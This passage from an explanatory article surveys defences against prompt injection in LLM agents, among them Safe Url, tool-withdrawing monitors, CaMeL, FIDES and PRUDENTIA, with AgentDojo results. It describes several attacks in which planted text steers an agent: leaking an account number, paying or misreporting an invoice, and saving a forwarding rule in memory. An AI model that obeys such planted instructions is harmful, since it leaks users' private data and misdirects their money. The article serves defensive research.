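4. If it isn't, the software either tells the agent to try something else or warns the user and asks for a decision.

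OpenAI decided against relying on a list of trusted websites. Many trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere, so a link to one can lead to an attacker's site. A strict list would also produce frequent warnings, and people would learn to click through them without reading.

Some links that fail the check are useful. OpenAI's help page gives the example of a car search link that includes the user's home city, London. The user may be happy to share that, so the app asks them.

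OpenAI says that most attacks on ChatGPT try to get it to send secret information to a third party, and that most of those it knows about fail because the model refuses. It gives no figure for how many of the rest Safe Url catches. A public page with a false account number passes the check because, as OpenAI states, the check covers only data leaking through the address and doesn't make the page's content trustworthy.

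### Withdrawing tools

A blunter method is to take tools away once the agent has read something untrusted. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent has the user's account number in memory and can fetch web pages. A monitor, an ordinary program that checks every tool call, withdraws the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads the email. The model may still try to follow an instruction to send the number to a website, but the monitor denies the call.

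Dongol proved that this works, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs. The proof compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. Let *L* be the set of pairs of private values that an attacker can tell apart by watching an agent's messages. The agent is secure in this sense if

$$L_{\text{agent}}\subseteq L_{\text{reference}}$$

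This allows leaks that are part of the agent's task. If Alice wants the agent to send her calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, an attacker who gets the calendar by planting an instruction learns only what a meeting request would have revealed.

The theorem covers every way the model might misread text as an instruction, provided that each obeyed instruction makes a single tool call and the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The monitor also has to withdraw every tool such an instruction could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted text. Waiting until just before the agent looks up a secret is too late, because the agent may already have other private data in memory.

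The theorem concerns leaks, so it doesn't cover a fraudulent payment that reveals nothing. Dongol notes that a monitor that denied every call would also satisfy the definition. Alice's agent couldn't answer an email it had read if the monitor had withdrawn the sending tool.

### Fixing the plan first

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2025, lets the agent keep its tools but settles how it will use them before any untrusted text arrives. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, illustrate this with a short plan for telling Bob about a meeting, when Bob's email address is somewhere in a chat channel. CaMeL would handle it like this:

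1. A privileged model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a small program. The plan is to read the channel, extract Bob's address and send "Meeting at 3pm" to it.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and fetches the messages. The privileged model never reads them.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the messages and returns an email address. It has no tools.
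4. The interpreter stores the address in a variable, with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy written in ordinary code, which checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

An instruction planted in the channel to forward some files can't change the plan, because the model that writes plans never receives it. At most, it can make the quarantined model return the wrong address. A false message that Bob has changed address could do the same without giving any instruction. Fixing the plan in advance therefore prevents the extra action but leaves the plan's data open to both kinds of manipulation, so CaMeL also needs the tags.

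The policy has to be strict to help here, but a strict policy can also block legitimate plans. One of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules forbids direct messages to an untrusted recipient. That rule would stop a message to the attacker, but it would also reject this plan even without an attack, because Bob's address always comes from the channel.

### Labels that follow the data

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe a more flexible system from Microsoft called FIDES. Information-flow control attaches labels to data and carries them over to anything derived from it. FIDES labels each item as trusted or untrusted and records who may read it. If *z* is derived from *x* and *y*, its label is

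$$\ell_z=\ell_x\sqcup\ell_y$$

where ⊔ combines two labels into one at least as restrictive as either. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read the first email and Ben, Cara and Dev the second, only Ben and Cara may read the summary.

Two basic policies use these labels. The first permits an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if trusted data led to it. The second permits a message to be sent only if every recipient is allowed to read its contents, which limits what an attack can reveal even when the attack has influenced the decision to send.

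FIDES puts untrusted text in variables and shows the planner (the model that chooses the next action) only the variables' names. If the planner read an untrusted email directly, everything it did afterwards would be untrusted. When asked to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planner has an isolated model write the summary into a new variable, then sends that variable without reading it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that one of the emails could still make the isolated model write an empty summary.

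Unlike CaMeL's planner, this planner may open a variable when its next step depends on the content, but doing so makes its context untrusted and restricts what it can do next. To decide whether to create a calendar entry, it can ask the isolated model whether an email requests a meeting and receive only yes or no. A policy may reasonably accept this because a yes or no can't contain a new instruction, but the answer can still be wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to book a hotel if its rating is above 4, and a false rating would be enough to trigger the booking.

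### Security and completed tasks

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent. When FIDES used variables but no policy checks, 21 succeeded, about as many as with a simple filter that removed tools the task didn't need (20). No attack succeeded when FIDES also used policy checks.

That zero depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, and more against simpler agents with the same checks. Costa and colleagues inspected such cases and excluded some because the policy had blocked or permitted the action. They also excluded attacks that only altered the answer, such as an order to tell the user that a place is gorgeous and worth a visit. FIDES doesn't try to prevent those, so its impressive result applies only to forbidden actions.

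The table gives the share of ordinary tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked.

| Agent | Model | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | GPT-4o | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | GPT-4o | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| Basic, no checks | o1 | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
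| FIDES, with checks | o1 | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

The stronger model, o1, closed much of the gap in the first two settings. Banking results stayed low partly because many of the tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and allowed no successful injections of the kind it is meant to stop. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens.

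CaMeL has done much worse on newer tests. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues ran it on their 40 rewritten attacks on the content of answers and actions. One attack succeeded, compared with seven without a defence, but CaMeL completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. With a filter called PromptArmor instead, three attacks succeeded and the system completed 90% of the tasks. CaMeL's attack rate may be low partly because it finished so few tasks, which left fewer answers to corrupt.

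*AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark of open-ended tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan as it reads, so a fixed plan suits them poorly. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any model and that no attack succeeded. The lack of successful attacks is no evidence of security, because the agent did not complete any tasks. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on this benchmark because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each setting.

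Narisetty and colleagues also object that most of these results come from fixed attacks. Text detectors looked strong in such tests until attackers adapted. They tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules, using a small open model. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to 27%. The adaptive attack was probably weak, since it did worse than the standard attacks, as the researchers partly concede. The result is therefore only mild evidence that rules outside the model are harder to beat.

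### Successors and deployments

Nikolaou and colleagues' CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before CaMeL runs any of it. For example, if a plan would isolate a company computer without the required approval, the software detects the missing step and returns the plan to the planner for repair. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a screen. The planner writes every branch of the program in advance, and a quarantined model then reports what is on the screen so that the program can choose which branch to follow.

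Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, built PRUDENTIA on top of FIDES. PRUDENTIA's planner is given the policies and tries to avoid steps that would break them. With OpenAI's o3-mini and no human help, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. On a benchmark of simulated websites, it blocked every attack without asking for any approvals, while 15% to 61% of attacks diverted a basic agent. Users' tasks there were limited to posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the planner never needed to read the untrusted text.

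Google uses simpler rules in Workspace, its office software. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, lists user confirmation, cleaning of web addresses and limits on which tools can run after one another, all under a central policy engine. Staff can change these rules faster than they can retrain a model. Gavish gives no success rates. Some of the quick fixes block known text patterns. These fixes give the same result every time but may miss an attack that is worded differently.

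### Asking a person

When a policy blocks an action, the system can ask the user to approve it. Kolluri and colleagues counted these requests. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about 19 approvals over the AgentDojo tasks it completed, and FIDES needed about 37. Their completion rates were similar (73% and 76%). Fewer requests should help, because people who see many of them start approving without thinking. But the researchers assumed that a person would stop any harmful action, so their results don't show how often real users would do so.

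How much an approval protects depends on exactly what the person approves. In one of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply to an email, but the system records only that the agent may send one message. The agent follows a planted instruction and uses that permission to send her private data, so the monitor then blocks her real reply. If Alice approves the exact text instead, the agent can send nothing else. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matches the reply, but this leaks far less.

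Approval is weakest when the person sees only the model's summary of its planned action. A misled model may describe a payment to a fraudster as "pay the supplier's invoice", and the user will approve it because that was the request. Ordinary software should build the approval screen from the actual tool call, showing the amount, the account number and the source of each. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such screens to future work but suggest displaying the trust labels, which an attacker can't change. Safe Url similarly shows the user what information a link would send.

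PRUDENTIA can also ask the user to endorse a document. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But the endorsement also covers any job an attacker added, as it does when a user of IntentGuard marks an email as trusted.

### A $500 invoice reported as $50

In another version of Chang, Nikolić and colleagues' $500 invoice example, the user asks only for a summary, but a planted instruction tells the agent to pay the invoice. The table compares the controls that would help against that instruction, against the instruction to report a total of $50, and against an invoice that itself states $50.

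| Control | Order to pay | Order to report $50 | Invoice that states $50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to ignore planted orders | Often | Often | No |
| Safe Url | No | No | No |
| Plan fixed in advance, as in CaMeL | Yes | No | No |
| Trust labels, as in FIDES | Yes | Labels the answer untrusted | Labels the answer untrusted |
| Approval of the exact payment | Yes, if the person checks | No | No |
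| Comparing the summary with the printed total | No | Yes | No |
| Comparing the summary with the purchase order | No | Yes | Yes |

CaMeL and FIDES stop the payment because the user asked only for a summary. Neither has to detect that the instruction is an attack, so both would also stop a payment that the agent attempted because of a false warning about late fees.

They can't stop the wrong total, because the user asked for a total. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude such text-only harm from its aims. FIDES would label the $50 as untrusted, and software could display that label or withhold the answer. But a correct total of $500 from the same supplier would carry the same label, so the user would learn where the figure came from but not whether it was right. Only the two comparisons test the figure itself, and when the invoice is false, the evidence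 has to come from another document.

Actions are harder to separate from answers when the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, because the payment is part of the plan but the amount and account number come from untrusted text. In the AgentDojo tests, the FIDES policy for payments checked what had led to the call and ignored the labels on its arguments. It would let the agent pay any amount to any account that a false invoice gave, as long as the planner never opened the variables. A stricter policy could require trusted arguments, as one of Nikolaou and colleagues' example rules does, but it would also block every honest invoice.

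A company could instead take the account number from its own payment system and let the invoice set only the amount, up to a limit. A false total could then make the company pay its supplier the wrong amount, but that mistake is usually recoverable. The limit caps the loss whether an order, a disguised request or a false figure misled the model, but it doesn't correct the agent's error about what the company owes.

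### A planted rule in memory

Many agents keep notes for later conversations, and an injected instruction can tell the agent what to save in them. In another version of the invoice, the instruction tells the agent to save a rule to send a copy of every invoice to the attacker. Deleting the invoice afterwards does not delete the rule. When the agent next loads its memory, it may treat the rule as trusted guidance, even though the rule came from an untrusted document. If a planner like CaMeL's treated that memory as trusted, it could then include the forwarding step in its plan before reading anything suspicious.

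Chang, Nikolić and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw in information-flow control, and FIDES's formal model supports them. In that model, whatever a tool writes to storage gets a label at least as restrictive as the labels on everything that went into it, so the saved rule would remain untrusted. The protection fails if a product saves the text without its label. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted when its label is forgotten. Treating such data as untrusted by default would be much safer.

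An agent's saved notes can mislead it even if they contain no instructions. An agent might save a supplier's "new" account number from a false invoice and use it to check the next invoice. The numbers would match, and a system that gives more weight to internal records would treat the fraudster's own number as strong confirmation.

Asking the user before saving anything would help if the request shows the exact text and the document it came from. In the Albert Einstein attack on Copilot, the user's reply triggered the saving of a rule, but that reply was not consent. Labels on saved notes have a drawback, because an agent that reads an untrusted note at the start of a conversation loses some of its tools for the rest of it. Keeping such notes in variables until a task needs them would avoid most of that loss.
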